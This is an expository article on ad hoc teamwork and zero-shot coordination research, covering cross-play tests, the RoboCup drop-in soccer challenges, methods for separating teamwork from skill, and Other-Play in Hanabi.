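# What ad hoc teamwork research teaches about AI agents cooperating with unfamiliar partners

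## The problem of working with a partner one has never met

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an agent that cooperates well with partners it has never met, when nobody has arranged in advance how they will work together. The designer controls only that one agent. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a robot, a game-playing program or software built on a language model. A partner is any other agent, artificial or human, that it must act with. The problem was formally stated in 2010. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues found 464 papers that used the phrase "ad hoc teamwork". Much of the early work used robot soccer. A closely related problem, zero-shot coordination, came out of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward) in 2020. Researchers now study the same questions in agents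 built on large language models.

### The 2010 challenge

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, introduced the problem with the example of a bicycle accident. A traveller is walking through a park in a foreign country and does not speak the language. A cyclist crashes and is injured, and the few people nearby run to help. They need to phone for an ambulance, check that the cyclist is breathing, and look for a doctor or a police officer. But they are strangers, so none of them knows who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who can run fast, and some of them cannot talk to each other. They all want the same thing, so the difficulty is entirely in coordinating their efforts.

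A useful bystander has to take the others into account. If she has first-aid training, she should kneel by the cyclist, unless one of the others is a doctor, in which case she should find something else to do. She also has to work out what the others know, such as the emergency number, and how they will react to her. They will probably leave the call to her if she pulls out a phone, and they may well think she has fled if she runs off without saying anything.

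Stone and colleagues challenged the field to build an artificial agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute. Requiring that every member can contribute rules out hopeless cases. Partners may be slow, limited or odd, but each must be competent enough that some team including it could do the task.

Ad hoc teamwork research aims to build a single agent that can work with teammates it has never met. In ordinary robot soccer, one group programs the whole team and gives the robots "locker room agreements", which are positions and signals settled before kick-off. Stone and colleagues instead considered pick-up games, in which people who have never met form teams and play. A good player tends to take the centre of the field among weaker teammates and look for a supporting role among stronger ones. Early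 in the game, she may do things mainly to show the others what she is good at, such as kicking with her left foot. They also sketched a way to score artificial newcomers by swapping rival candidates into the same teams.

In 2010, agents seldom needed to work with unfamiliar partners, because robots ran for short periods and whoever built one member of a team generally built the rest. Stone and colleagues expected that to change once agents stayed in use longer than people were able to alter them, as had already happened with the old business programs that companies had to patch before the year 2000. They pictured rescue robots arriving at an earthquake from different parts of the world, and software agents arranging a meeting on behalf of different people.

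### What the problem assumes

Mirsky and colleagues boiled the problem down to three assumptions, and later papers mostly repeat them.

Agents in ad hoc teamwork start without prior coordination, meaning that they have not trained together and nobody has assigned roles. The newcomer may still have general expectations about how competent players behave, or a report from someone who has met these partners before, and the partners may know one another well. The line between having and lacking prior coordination is not always sharp. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who have never practised together often agree on something first, such as who will play in goal, or how to read hints in Hanabi, a card game where players see everyone's cards except their own. Earlier research had mostly not studied this middle case.

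The second assumption is that the designer has no control over the partners, though the agent can influence what they do. Stone and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with three arms. A teacher and a learner take turns to pull, aiming to maximise their combined winnings. The teacher knows what each arm pays on average and can pull any of them. The learner can reach only the two worse arms, and it always pulls whichever has paid better so far. Playing alone, the teacher would pull the best arm every time. When playing with the learner, it may do better to pull a worse arm sometimes, because the learner sees the result and may choose better afterwards. The learner "is what it is", so the designer cannot make the obvious improvement of reprogramming it.

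*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example. Several robots carry packages around a warehouse, and the designer can program only one, perhaps because the others run proprietary software. How that robot should behave depends on the robots around it. It can hurry if a nearby robot is cautious and slows down to avoid crashes, but it should hold back if the other robot is reckless.

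The third assumption is that teammates share a goal. In the bicycle example, the bystanders' interests match perfectly. Mirsky and colleagues also allow teammates to have different individual incentives. A forward's contract may include a bonus for goals and a midfielder's a bonus for assists, as long as neither bonus conflicts with winning the match.

### Two levers

A small game can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. Two players each pull one of two levers, left or right, without talking. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise.

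A *policy* is a rule for choosing an agent's actions based on what it has seen and done so far. Here the agent has nothing to see, so "always pull left" is a complete policy. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner. If the partner always pulls left, the best response is to pull left too.

Suppose a program learns the game by practising with a copy of itself, which is called *self-play*. At first both copies pull at random. If they happen to match on the left a few times, the reward strengthens the habit, and soon both always pull left. A second run of the same training, with different luck, ends with both copies always pulling right. Each pair scores a perfect 1. But when an agent from one pair plays with an agent from the other, they score 0 every time, because nothing in either policy would make it switch. Testing separately developed agents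 together in this way is called *cross-play*.

Each agent plays a best response to the partner it trained with, so neither has learned the game badly. But each has learned a *convention*, a way of acting that works only because the partner follows it too, and that an equally good alternative could replace. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) turn this definition into a test for arbitrary conventions, which checks whether a different, equivalent signal could serve the same purpose or two interchangeable players could swap roles. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe robots that approach each other head-on and learn through self-play to swerve, to the left in some training runs and to the right in others. Robots from different runs then crash half the time.

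Researchers routinely measure that "half the time" figure by training the same method several times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of chance events in a run), and then pairing agents across runs. This is called *inter-seed cross-play*. If a method settles on left or right with equal probability, its average score over many runs is 1 in self-play and 0.5 in inter-seed cross-play. According to Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, researchers usually take a large gap between the two scores to mean that the agents rely on arbitrary habits from training, and a small gap to mean that they do about as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones.

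Researchers test agents trained from different random seeds as a substitute for a better test, in which several independent groups would build agents from the same published description and then pair them. That test is too expensive. The substitute can overstate how well a method works. If the training code happened to try the left lever first every time, all its runs would agree on left and inter-seed cross-play would be perfect, but the agents would still score 0 with another group's agent that pulls the right lever. Chirra and colleagues therefore treat a high inter-seed score as necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers.

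### The formal model

Most papers model the situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in some state. Each agent sees only part of that state ("partially observable") and picks an action using only its own record of what it has seen and done ("decentralised"). The combined actions move the world to a new state, possibly with some randomness. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the actions, not on how the world got there. All the agents then receive the same reward. The score of a set of policies is its expected total reward over the game, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

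The two-lever example is the simplest case, with one step and no hidden information. Hanabi is more complex because each player lacks different information and has to infer it from what the others do.

*JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for the field, states the aim of ad hoc teamwork as the highest average score across a set of *held-out partners*, which the agent never met in training. Although best responses are easy to define, nobody can compute them exactly outside small games, so researchers approximate them, usually by training an agent against one fixed partner.

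### One agent, or a rule for everybody

Zero-shot coordination uses the same model but starts from a different question. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several designers who each build agents for situations none of them can foresee, and who cannot consult each other once those situations arise. The researchers ask "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" Their example is self-driving cars from competing firms, which meet in unfamiliar traffic every day. The goal is a general method for building agents separately that can work together the first time they meet.

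The two problems can call for opposite behaviour in the same game. In a game used by Hu and colleagues, two players each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers pay 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth pays 0.9. The levers have no labels that both players can see, so the players have no shared way to distinguish the nine.

Suppose first that the partner was trained by ordinary self-play and has settled on one of the nine identical levers, but the ad hoc agent doesn't know which. The agent's best response is to pull any one of the nine, for an expected score of one ninth, or about 0.11. It shouldn't pull the tenth lever, because such a partner never does. Now suppose that both designers have adopted the same sensible rule, such as "avoid any choice that has an exact twin". Both agents pull the tenth lever and score 0.9 every time. Treutlein and colleagues use this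 contrast to distinguish ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination. In ad hoc teamwork, researchers look for a best response to whatever partners they are given, including badly designed ones. Researchers in zero-shot coordination can shape all the agents, because they assume that the agents' designers are also trying to make them compatible.

Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers may share high-level ideas for a learning method in advance, but no seeds, parameters or code. If designers could share code, they could simply write "pull the third lever", and their agents would coordinate without anyone having learned about cooperation with strangers.

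Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. This makes sense as a description of the test, since an agent meets a stranger in either case, but it obscures a difference in what a designer can hope to change. A company that can persuade its competitors to adopt a common rule has more options than one whose agent must work with existing agents it cannot change.

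Mixed-motive cooperation differs from both because the players no longer share a common reward. In the two-lever game, for example, a match on the left might pay one player 2 points and the other 1, with the amounts reversed on the right. The players still want to match, but they disagree about which lever to choose. Each now has a reason to hold out, bluff about its next move, or ignore a clear signal, none of which could help either player in the original game. An agent that predicts its partner perfectly can still end up with a poor outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) accordingly lists miscoordination and conflict as separate kinds of failure, along with collusion.

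### How language-model agents come to meet strangers

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it take actions such as running programs, searching the web, and sending messages. Such agents encounter unfamiliar partners in several ways. Hayler and colleagues mention Cursor, a coding tool in which agents that use different companies' models work on the same software. Two people's assistants may have to agree on a date on their behalf. An agent may also hand part of a job to a service that another firm runs.

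Google announced a standard for that last case, the Agent2Agent Protocol, in April 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes how it works. An agent that offers a service publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its address, the formats it accepts and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, sends a message, and gets back either an answer or a task whose progress it can follow. The requesting agent sees what the other agent sends back, but not the reasoning, memory or tools behind it.

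This is very close to the situation in 2010, except that the agents have agreed in advance on a message format. The card ensures that a message will arrive and that the other side can parse it. It does not establish whether "finish the report by Friday" includes checking the figures, or which of two agents should act first when both could. The parties may also have different interests. In Rijo's advertising example, a publisher's selling agent deals with an advertiser's buying agent, which is a mixed-motive setting from the start.

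It is less clear how often such meetings happen. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), the project's own announcement, reports more than 150 backing organisations and production use in supply chains and financial services. By Rijo's figure, only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. Dougherty (2026), a developer who likes it, concedes in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that usage is still low and that even the most advanced work with several agents takes place on a single machine. So the protocol makes encounters between strangers possible, but most agents probably still work with partners that one developer chose for them. That choice offers limited protection against unfamiliarity, since the partners may run on models from different companies.

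Researchers test language models as partners in three set-ups, two of which have confusingly similar names. A *text agent* is a model that is prompted for each action in turn. It receives a description of the game, its role and the history so far, and replies with a move. Its policy isn't written down, so Hayler and colleagues gave a model the same situation 100 times and counted the answers to find out what it tends to do. A *code agent* is a model that writes a whole policy as a program in one pass, covering every role in the game. The program then plays without the model. Hayler and colleagues treat each program as the counterpart of one training run, so they can pair two programs by the same model and measure something like inter-seed cross-play.

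A *coding agent* also writes a program, but it has tools. Chirra and colleagues define it as a model together with a harness, the software through which the model edits files and runs code. Claude Code and Codex are examples. Before the real game starts, the coding agent drafts a policy, runs it, looks at the scores and revises, as often as its budget allows. The model's parameters stay fixed, and all the learning takes place in the program. Results for one kind of agent do not apply to another. Hayler and colleagues saw code agents fail at very simple coordination games, while Chirra and colleagues, with newer models and the chance to revise, got strong results on much harder ones.

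But the coding agents in those experiments could test their drafts only in self-play. Self-play doesn't help them choose between the two levers, because "always left" and "always right" both get a perfect score. If two separately written programs choose the same lever, the reason must be either the instruction to suit an unknown partner or what the models already know.

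## Telling teamwork apart from individual skill: the robot soccer drop-in games

An agent may score well with strangers because it cooperates well, or because it is so good at the task that its partners hardly matter. Robot soccer researchers encountered this problem early and spent several years trying to distinguish the two. They had an unusual resource in the dozens of soccer-playing agents that separate groups around the world had already built.

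### The 2010 procedure

The scoring method that Stone and colleagues sketched in 2010 compares two candidates for a place in a team. The tester needs a family of tasks (say, soccer matches against various opponents), a numerical score, and a pool of possible partners. The test then runs as follows:

1. Pick a task at random.
2. Draw a random group of at least two agents from the pool, accepting only groups whose expected score on that task reaches a set minimum.
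3. Remove one member of the group at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the gap, run the task and note the score. Then do the same with the second candidate.
5. Repeat many times, adding up each candidate's scores.

The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player, for that family of tasks and that pool of partners.

Both candidates face the same tasks and the same partners, so neither can win just by being placed in stronger groups. A candidate also can't rely on one favourite role, because the tester removes a member at random. If the goalkeeper is removed, a good candidate should notice and go in goal.

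Stone and colleagues did not say how wide the pool of partners should be or how many times to repeat the test, and a different pool could reverse the result. They let the candidates know the pool in advance, perhaps only as a limit such as "no partner moves faster than 2 metres per second", but not which partners they will get. The total score also mixes skill with teamwork. A robot that runs twice as fast as everyone else and ignores its partners may well outscore a slower one that passes at the right moment. Someone who only wants to win the match should pick the fast robot, but a researcher learns very little from the scores about whether a method of cooperating works.

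### Pick-up games at RoboCup

Stone and colleagues had suggested trying ad hoc teamwork at RoboCup, an annual robotics competition. In 2013, three of its leagues held pick-up games. *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) describes the results.

In the physical league, the Standard Platform League, everyone uses the same 57-centimetre humanoid robot, the Nao. In the 2D simulation league, the players are discs on a flat pitch with ready-made commands such as "dash" and "kick", so the league is mostly about strategy. The 3D simulation league models the Nao with 22 joints and realistic physics, so an agent has to walk and kick without falling over.

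In the physical league, six entrants played four five-minute games, with one or two robots from each entrant in a game. In 2D, nine entrants supplied two players each for seven games. In 3D, ten entrants supplied two players each for four games of ten against ten. The 3D games had no goalkeepers because the organisers wanted more goals.

The organisers mixed players from different entrants on both sides and changed the line-ups from game to game, rather than swapping rivals into a single vacancy as in the 2010 procedure. They credited each player with the average goal difference of its games, so a 3–1 win counted as +2 for every player on the winning side and −2 for every player on the losing side. In the simulation leagues, a pairing program evened out how often players played with and against each other. With enough games, this rotation serves the same purpose as the swapping. Most players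 had one partner from their own laboratory, so the sides were not made up entirely of strangers.

The organisers published a simple, optional message format in advance. In the physical league, a robot could use it to tell its partners where it was, where it thought the ball was, how uncertain it was, how long ago it had last seen the ball, and whether it had fallen over. Most entrants in the physical league used the format, but the only 3D entrant to do so was UT Austin Villa, the University of Texas team to which MacAlpine and colleagues belong. They had written a routine that compared partners' reports with the agent's own observations and stopped using reports from inaccurate partners, but no other entrant sent it any reports during the challenge.

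Only the physical league used human judges. Three judges scored each robot's teamwork from 0 to 10, with instructions to disregard individual skill. To keep them impartial, the organisers asked entrants to cover identifying marks and looked for judges who would not recognise a robot by its walk. The judges still disagreed sharply at times. MacAlpine and colleagues report that in the third game, two judges gave one robot a 6 and the third gave it a 0. The final score added the judges' average to the goal difference, scaled so that the best entrant got 10 points for goals. On that scale the worst entrant got −11, while the judges' averages ranged only from 3.4 to 6.7, so goals counted for much more than planned.

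### Seven games and 4,200 games

A handful of games is far too few to rank soccer agents, so after the competition MacAlpine and colleagues used the programs that entrants had released to replay the simulation challenges many more times. In the 2D challenge, the nine entrants could be split into two sides in 840 ways. The researchers played each matchup five times, for a total of 4,200 games.

| 2D entrant | Main competition (place among these nine) | Official drop-in place (7 games) | Replay place (4,200 games) | Average goal difference in replays |
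|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCPerspolis | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.025 |
| Yushan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.583 |
| AUTMasterminds | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1.711 |
| UT Austin Villa | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1.659 |
| ITAndroids | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1.379 |
| Axiom | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.315 |
| HfutEngine | 9 | 6 | 7 | −2.076 |
| FCPortugal | 6 | 8 | 8 | −3.379 |
| WrightEagle | 1 | 7 | 9 | −6.218 |

AUTMasterminds went from last at the competition to third in the replays, which chance may partly explain. Each entrant appeared in 2,800 of the replays, and the standard error of its average (the typical size of the chance error) was about 0.15 goals. An entrant's result therefore varied by about 8 goals from one game to the next because of luck and changing line-ups. An average over four or five games is typically off by nearly 4 goals, and only 5.2 goals separated first place from last at the competition. MacAlpine and colleagues also note that they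 used different computers from those at RoboCup, which may have changed how some agents behaved.

In 3D they played all 126 possible line-ups five times each, for 630 games. The official winner, BoldHearts, dropped to fourth, and UT Austin Villa rose from a tie for seventh to second. Two years later, in 2015, CIT3D also dropped, from second in the eight official games to seventh in 1,260 replays, according to *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine and Stone, 2017).

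WrightEagle was the best of the nine entrants in ordinary soccer and the worst as a partner. A bug made it a bad partner, so its results don't prove that skill and teamwork are different things. Its agent often stood still and stopped going for the ball, but partners kept passing to it, and opponents took the ball. The agents of HfutEngine and FCPortugal also failed, but they crashed and left the game altogether, and their sides did better with a player missing than WrightEagle's did with one standing still. MacAlpine and colleagues concluded that a good agent should learn not to pass to a partner that never moves, which apparently none of the other agents did.

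A rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The 2D ranks in the table have a correlation of 0.02, or 0.45 without WrightEagle. In 3D, MacAlpine and colleagues at first saw no strong correlation for 2013, only a trend for better soccer teams to supply better drop-in players. MacAlpine and Stone later reported correlations of 0.58 for 2013, 0.79 for 2014 and 0.73 for 2015, and called the relationship strong. So the popular reading, that soccer skill is a poor guide to being a good partner, fits little in simulation beyond the 2D league of 2013. For anyone who wants to measure teamwork, a strong correlation is more worrying than a weak one, because it suggests that drop-in games may mostly measure skill.

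### Coordination that came with the code

Most of the 2D entrants had built their agents on agent2d, a complete soccer team that anyone can download and modify. It has default formations for eleven players and assigns each player a position by shirt number. If eleven strangers all kept those defaults, they would spread out across the pitch in good order without exchanging a message, because the shared code would serve as their locker room agreement. An observer might mistake this for skilful cooperation.

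The organisers expected this. They cut the 2D games to seven a side so that the eleven-player formations no longer fitted, and they assigned shirt numbers at random. Every side had the same standard agent2d goalkeeper as its seventh player. The organisers also banned the "coach", an extra agent that watches the whole pitch and sends advice.

This removed the most obvious shared convention but not all of them. Agents built on agent2d still shared its routines for passing, dribbling and marking opponents unless their designers had replaced them, and the organisers encouraged everyone to use its message format. MacAlpine and colleagues did not measure how much hidden coordination remained. The problem is general, and it may be worse for language models, which have learned from much the same text. If agents from separate laboratories share conventions, a test that treats them as strangers will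 overstate how well they cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### The striker that would not pass

MacAlpine and colleagues also changed parts of their own agent, one at a time, and tested each version in the full set of replays. The 3D agent normally went to the ball if it was the closest player on its side, then kicked or dribbled it towards the opponents' goal. Otherwise it stayed two metres behind the ball. At kick-off it waited to see whether a partner would take the kick, and went to the ball if nobody did.

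| Version of the 3D agent | Average goal difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Only dribbles, never kicks | 1.370 | 0.064 |
| Full agent | 0.784 | 0.065 |
| Never steps in to take the kick-off | 0.676 | 0.065 |
| Chooses its role dynamically | 0.568 | 0.071 |

The version that never kicked, and so never passed, was by far the best, with a lead of 0.586 goals, more than six times the chance error of about 0.09 in the difference. MacAlpine and colleagues suggest that each pass was likely to give the ball to a worse player, because UT Austin Villa's agent was probably better on the ball than most of its partners. The team had won the 3D league in 2011 and 2012 and come second in 2013.

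This counts as good teamwork if good teamwork means playing a best response to one's partners. Stone and colleagues had written in 2010 that an agent among weaker players should go to the ball more often. But the agent's designers had removed its ability to kick, and this happened to suit its weak partners. The agent had not worked out that they were weak. With better partners, the same change could easily have hurt the team's goal difference. A judge watching for cooperation would probably have given the agent low marks with either set of partners.

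The other differences are smaller. Stepping in to take the kick-off seemed to help by 0.108 goals, not much more than the chance error. Dynamic roles, which move an agent to whichever useful position has nobody nearby, made the 3D agent worse by 0.216 goals, a little over twice the chance error. In 2D, the agent averaged 1.659 goals with dynamic roles and 1.473 with fixed ones, with standard errors of 0.153 and 0.157. MacAlpine and colleagues call that promising, and it makes sense that dynamic roles would help, since most of the other 2D agents kept fixed roles and somebody had to fit in around them. But the gap of 0.186 is smaller than its own chance error of about 0.22, so even after 4,200 games it is unclear whether adapting to partners in this way did any good.

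All of these experiments concern one entrant's agent, because in 2013 nobody collected the others' strategies. MacAlpine and colleagues helped write the rules, competed under them and then ran the replays. Their agent moved up in both simulation leagues in those replays. Nothing suggests that they biased the results, and they reported that their agent would have done better without its kicks.

### Subtracting skill from the score

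In 2017, MacAlpine and Stone tried to directly separate teamwork from individual skill. They estimated how well an agent should do on mixed teams from its skill alone, and counted the difference between its actual and estimated performance as teamwork.

To estimate skill, they have agents play in sides made up entirely of copies. If a full side of agent *a* beats a full side of agent *b* by 1.36 goals on average, the relative skill of *a* over *b* is 1.36. They then predict the score of any mixed game by averaging the relative skills of all pairs of opponents. Over all possible line-ups, the pairs that don't include *a* cancel out, because *b*'s advantage over *c* is exactly *c*'s disadvantage against *b*. What remains is a short formula:

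skill(*a*) = (sum of *a*'s relative skill over every other agent) ÷ (*K* × (*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of agents in the challenge and *K* is the number of different agents on a side. The division by *K* is there because *a* is only one part of its side. The measure of teamwork is then:

teamwork(*a*) = *a*'s actual average goal difference in mixed games − skill(*a*)

To check the method, MacAlpine and Stone built ten 3D agents with known levels of skill and teamwork. Five cooperated normally and differed only in top walking speed, from 100% down to 60% of the maximum. The other five had the same speeds but ran for the ball even when an unfamiliar partner was closer or already had it. They behaved normally with exact copies of themselves, so their skill figures were the same as those of the cooperative agents with the same speeds.

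A full side of the fastest polite agents beat full sides of the 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% agents by an average of 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals, for a total of 4.11. There were two agents at each speed, so the total doubles to 8.22. The equally fast rude agent adds nothing. Dividing by 45, which is the five players on a side times the nine other agents, gives a skill score of 0.183. The polite agent averaged 0.204 in 1,260 mixed games, so its teamwork score is 0.204 − 0.183 = 0.021. The equally fast rude agent averaged 0.109 in the mixed games, for a teamwork score of −0.074.

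By goal difference alone, the fastest rude agent came third of the ten, ahead of three slower polite agents. After the subtraction, all five polite agents ranked above all five rude ones, as intended.

But the formula also favoured weak agents. The best teamwork scores went to the polite agents with top speeds of 70% and 60%, which differed from the faster polite agents only in speed. When MacAlpine and Stone widened the range of speeds, a polite agent at 40% scored 0.440, and a rude agent at 50% scored higher than three polite ones. This is probably because the formula counts every teammate's skill equally, whereas a slow robot does little harm if faster partners reach the ball first.

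MacAlpine and Stone correct for this bias by adding reference agents that treat teammates the same way but move at different speeds. Since these agents have equal teamwork by construction, any differences in their teamwork scores must come from the bias. They draw a curve through those differences and use it to correct the other agents' scores. The correction at 50% speed is −0.121, which lowers the rude agent's score from −0.004 to −0.125, back below all the polite ones. This method requires a larger tournament, and its result depends on which agents serve as the reference.

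MacAlpine and Stone then applied the method to the ten entrants of the 2015 3D challenge and five added reference agents. These fifteen agents can form 378,378 match-ups. MacAlpine and Stone played 1,000 games and predicted the results of the rest with a regression, which estimates a strength for each agent and an adjustment for each pair of partners and each pair of opponents. In earlier trials that used half of the games, such predictions had cut the squared error by 50% in one data set and 70% in another, compared with averaging the games played.

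UT Austin Villa came first, with a corrected teamwork score of 0.375. FUT-K, the runner-up in the main competition, had the second-highest skill of the ten entrants but a teamwork score of −0.228. The correction moved HfutEngine3D, by far the weakest entrant, from the best teamwork score (0.654) to the third worst (−0.446). MacAlpine and Stone looked at how the agents played and found that most of those with low uncorrected scores got in their partners' way when going for the ball, while UT Austin Villa's agent deliberately avoided running into partners.

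The method's weak point is its measure of skill. As MacAlpine and Stone acknowledge, a team of copies may win because its members coordinate well with one another. If an entrant improves a passing routine that works only between copies, its skill figure rises and lowers its teamwork score, although it plays with strangers exactly as before. The subtraction therefore measures how much an agent gains or loses by moving from copies of itself to strangers, much like the gap between self-play and cross-play. Many tasks for language models allow a cleaner comparison, because one model can also do them alone.

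### Three years with real robots

The physical league made its drop-in games a full competition, which all its teams had to enter in 2014 and 2015. In those years every robot in a game was supposed to come from a different team. Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*, count 56 entries from 30 organisations over the three years, and about 85 hours of robot playing time. By 2018 the league's rule book (RoboCup, 2018) listed a mixed-team tournament but no drop-in games. The league has since merged into a new RoboCup league for humanoid soccer, which first played in 2026.

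Nobody could replay thousands of games with real robots. Each entrant played six to eight, so the organisers relied on judges to identify teamwork that the score didn't reflect. The judges' ranking correlated with the ranking by goals at 0.83 in 2013 and 0.36 in 2014, and with the ranking by results at 0.51 in 2015. Genter and colleagues infer that the judges were assessing something other than results. Some of the difference was surely noise, because many judges learned of the job shortly before kick-off and were unsure when to award points. Under the 2014 rules, judges were supposed to justify some of their marks, but they hardly ever did.

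The scoring rules also affected how teams played. In 2014 some entrants avoided playing in goal because they thought a goalkeeper had few chances to impress the judges. In RoboCup's *2016 Drop-in Player Strategies*, the German team B-Human explained that its robot, which did not pass in normal games, tried to pass in drop-in games because passes earned points. B-Human had also programmed the robot to point at a partner when passing or leaving the ball to it, and to wave when waiting for a pass, so that the judges could tell these actions were deliberate.

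Messages between the robots caused more trouble than the organisers had expected. In 2014 the rules required every robot to send standard messages, but nobody checked, and some robots sent nothing or left fields blank. In 2015 a program monitored the messages and kept silent robots off the pitch. Correctly formatted messages could still be inaccurate, because a robot that is wrong about its own position will report the wrong position for both itself and the ball. Of the 19 entrants that described how they used messages in 2015, seven ignored everything they received and three checked messages before using them. B-Human, for example, trusted a partner only after several of its ball sightings had matched B-Human's own.

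It is hard to say which way of handling partners' messages worked best. The top four teams in 2015 all used the messages, and two of them filtered out unreliable ones. The fifth-place team, NTU RoboPAL, ignored all messages and just found the ball and kicked it. HTWK, the 2015 winner, reported a year later that its tests had gone better when its robot ignored other players' messages.

Ordinary soccer results predicted drop-in results less well here than in the 3D simulation. The correlations were 0.73 among the six entrants in 2013, 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015. With so few games per robot, chance alone would lower these correlations. Still, the Australian team that won the main competition in both 2014 and 2015 finished ninth in the drop-in competition both years. Practice with unfamiliar teammates may have helped more than skill at ordinary soccer. Four of the top five in 2014 had played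 in a trial drop-in competition at the German Open a few months earlier, and the same four finished at the top again in 2015, after another trial. They may have learned how to cooperate with unfamiliar robots in general, or just what the other robots in this league tended to do.

In both years the organisers fielded the five best drop-in players as a team against the champion of the main competition. In 2014 this side lost 4–2, a respectable result against a team that had conceded one goal in seven games. In 2015 it lost 5–0. Several of its robots went for the ball at once, and none consistently held a position in attack or defence. Genter and colleagues suggest that the programmers had learned to be wary of bad partners, and that their robots could not adjust when their partners were good.

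## Why agents trained together fail with outsiders

The mixed team that lost 5–0 in 2015 combined robots from different groups, with different code and behavior. Agents can fail together just as badly when their training runs differ only by chance, as in the two-lever game.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly larger game, in which agents trained by self-play also give up a safe option. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. If both choose the first action, or both choose the second, they score 2 points. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 2. If either player chooses the third, they score 1 whatever the other does.

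Suppose an agent learns this game in self-play, and its copy starts out choosing at random. The third action is best at first because it always earns 1 point, while the other two average a third of a point each. But early training is noisy, and the copy may drift to choosing the first action 60% of the time, the second 15% and the third 25%. The first action then averages 1.15 points, more than the third. Both copies choose it more often, which raises its average further, until they earn 2 points every time. Another run may drift to the second action and also earn 2. When agents from these two runs meet, they lose 2 points every time. Across pairs drawn from a large population of such agents, the average score is 0, although the third action would have earned 1 with any partner.

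### Hanabi

Much of the research on this problem uses the card game Hanabi, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed as a test for AI. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) sets out the rules. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Every correctly placed card earns a point, so a perfect game scores 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint such as "these two cards are blue". Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and each discard returns one. The third wrong play ends the game, and under the rules of *The Hanabi Challenge* the team then scores zero.

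Hanabi's eight hint tokens are too few to describe every card, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. Someone who points out a single blue card may well mean "play it now". Agents trained in self-play also develop extra meanings for hints, but nothing keeps those meanings related to the literal ones. If one copy of an agent hints a colour and the other happens to make a useful move, the reward strengthens both habits, and the hint comes to stand for that move.

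In the card game Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard the partner's first card. A second agent, trained by the same method, interpreted that hint as an instruction to play its second card. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) call such private codes "handshakes" in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*.

Forkel and colleagues trained two-player agents with independent PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which each agent treats its partners as part of the environment. When Chirra and colleagues retested four of these agents, they averaged 24.53 points in self-play but 15.63 in inter-seed cross-play. The cross-play average has a standard error of 2.13, so some pairs scored much higher than others. Because a failed game counts as zero, the average can also combine nearly perfect games with complete failures.

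### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced along with zero-shot coordination, changes what an agent practises against. In self-play, training looks for the policy with the highest score *J*(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the parts that the two players follow. Other-Play looks for the policy with the highest value of

average over all φ in Φ of *J*(π¹, φ(π²))

Here Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, and φ is one of them. A symmetry relabels situations and actions without changing the game itself. For example, if a robot has to reach the centre of a square room, mirroring the room and swapping the commands "left" and "right" makes the task no easier or harder. Other-Play therefore scores a policy by how well it does with a partner that follows the same policy, but with situations and actions relabelled by a random symmetry.

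In the ten-lever game, two players score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Any shuffle of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, meaning that it leaves the game unchanged. If those levers are shuffled at random for one player, the policy "both pull lever 3" averages only 0.11, no better than a blind guess among the nine. The policy "both pull the tenth lever" still earns 0.9 because no shuffle moves that lever. With a stranger, the tenth lever would be the better choice even if it paid only 0.12. In self-play, however, the lever 3 policy scores higher, with 1 point against 0.9. In 30 training runs of each method, self-play agents earned 1 point with their own copies but failed with agents from other runs, while Other-Play agents, which are trained with these shuffles, earned 0.9 in both cases.

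The training program gives each agent its own random labels at the start of every practice game. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of shuffling the five colours. One agent may see red where the other sees blue, so a code such as "blue means discard your first card" earns nothing on average. An ordinary hint still works, because the labels on the stacks change along with those on the cards.

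The researchers added Other-Play to SAD, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They trained twelve agents for each version, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

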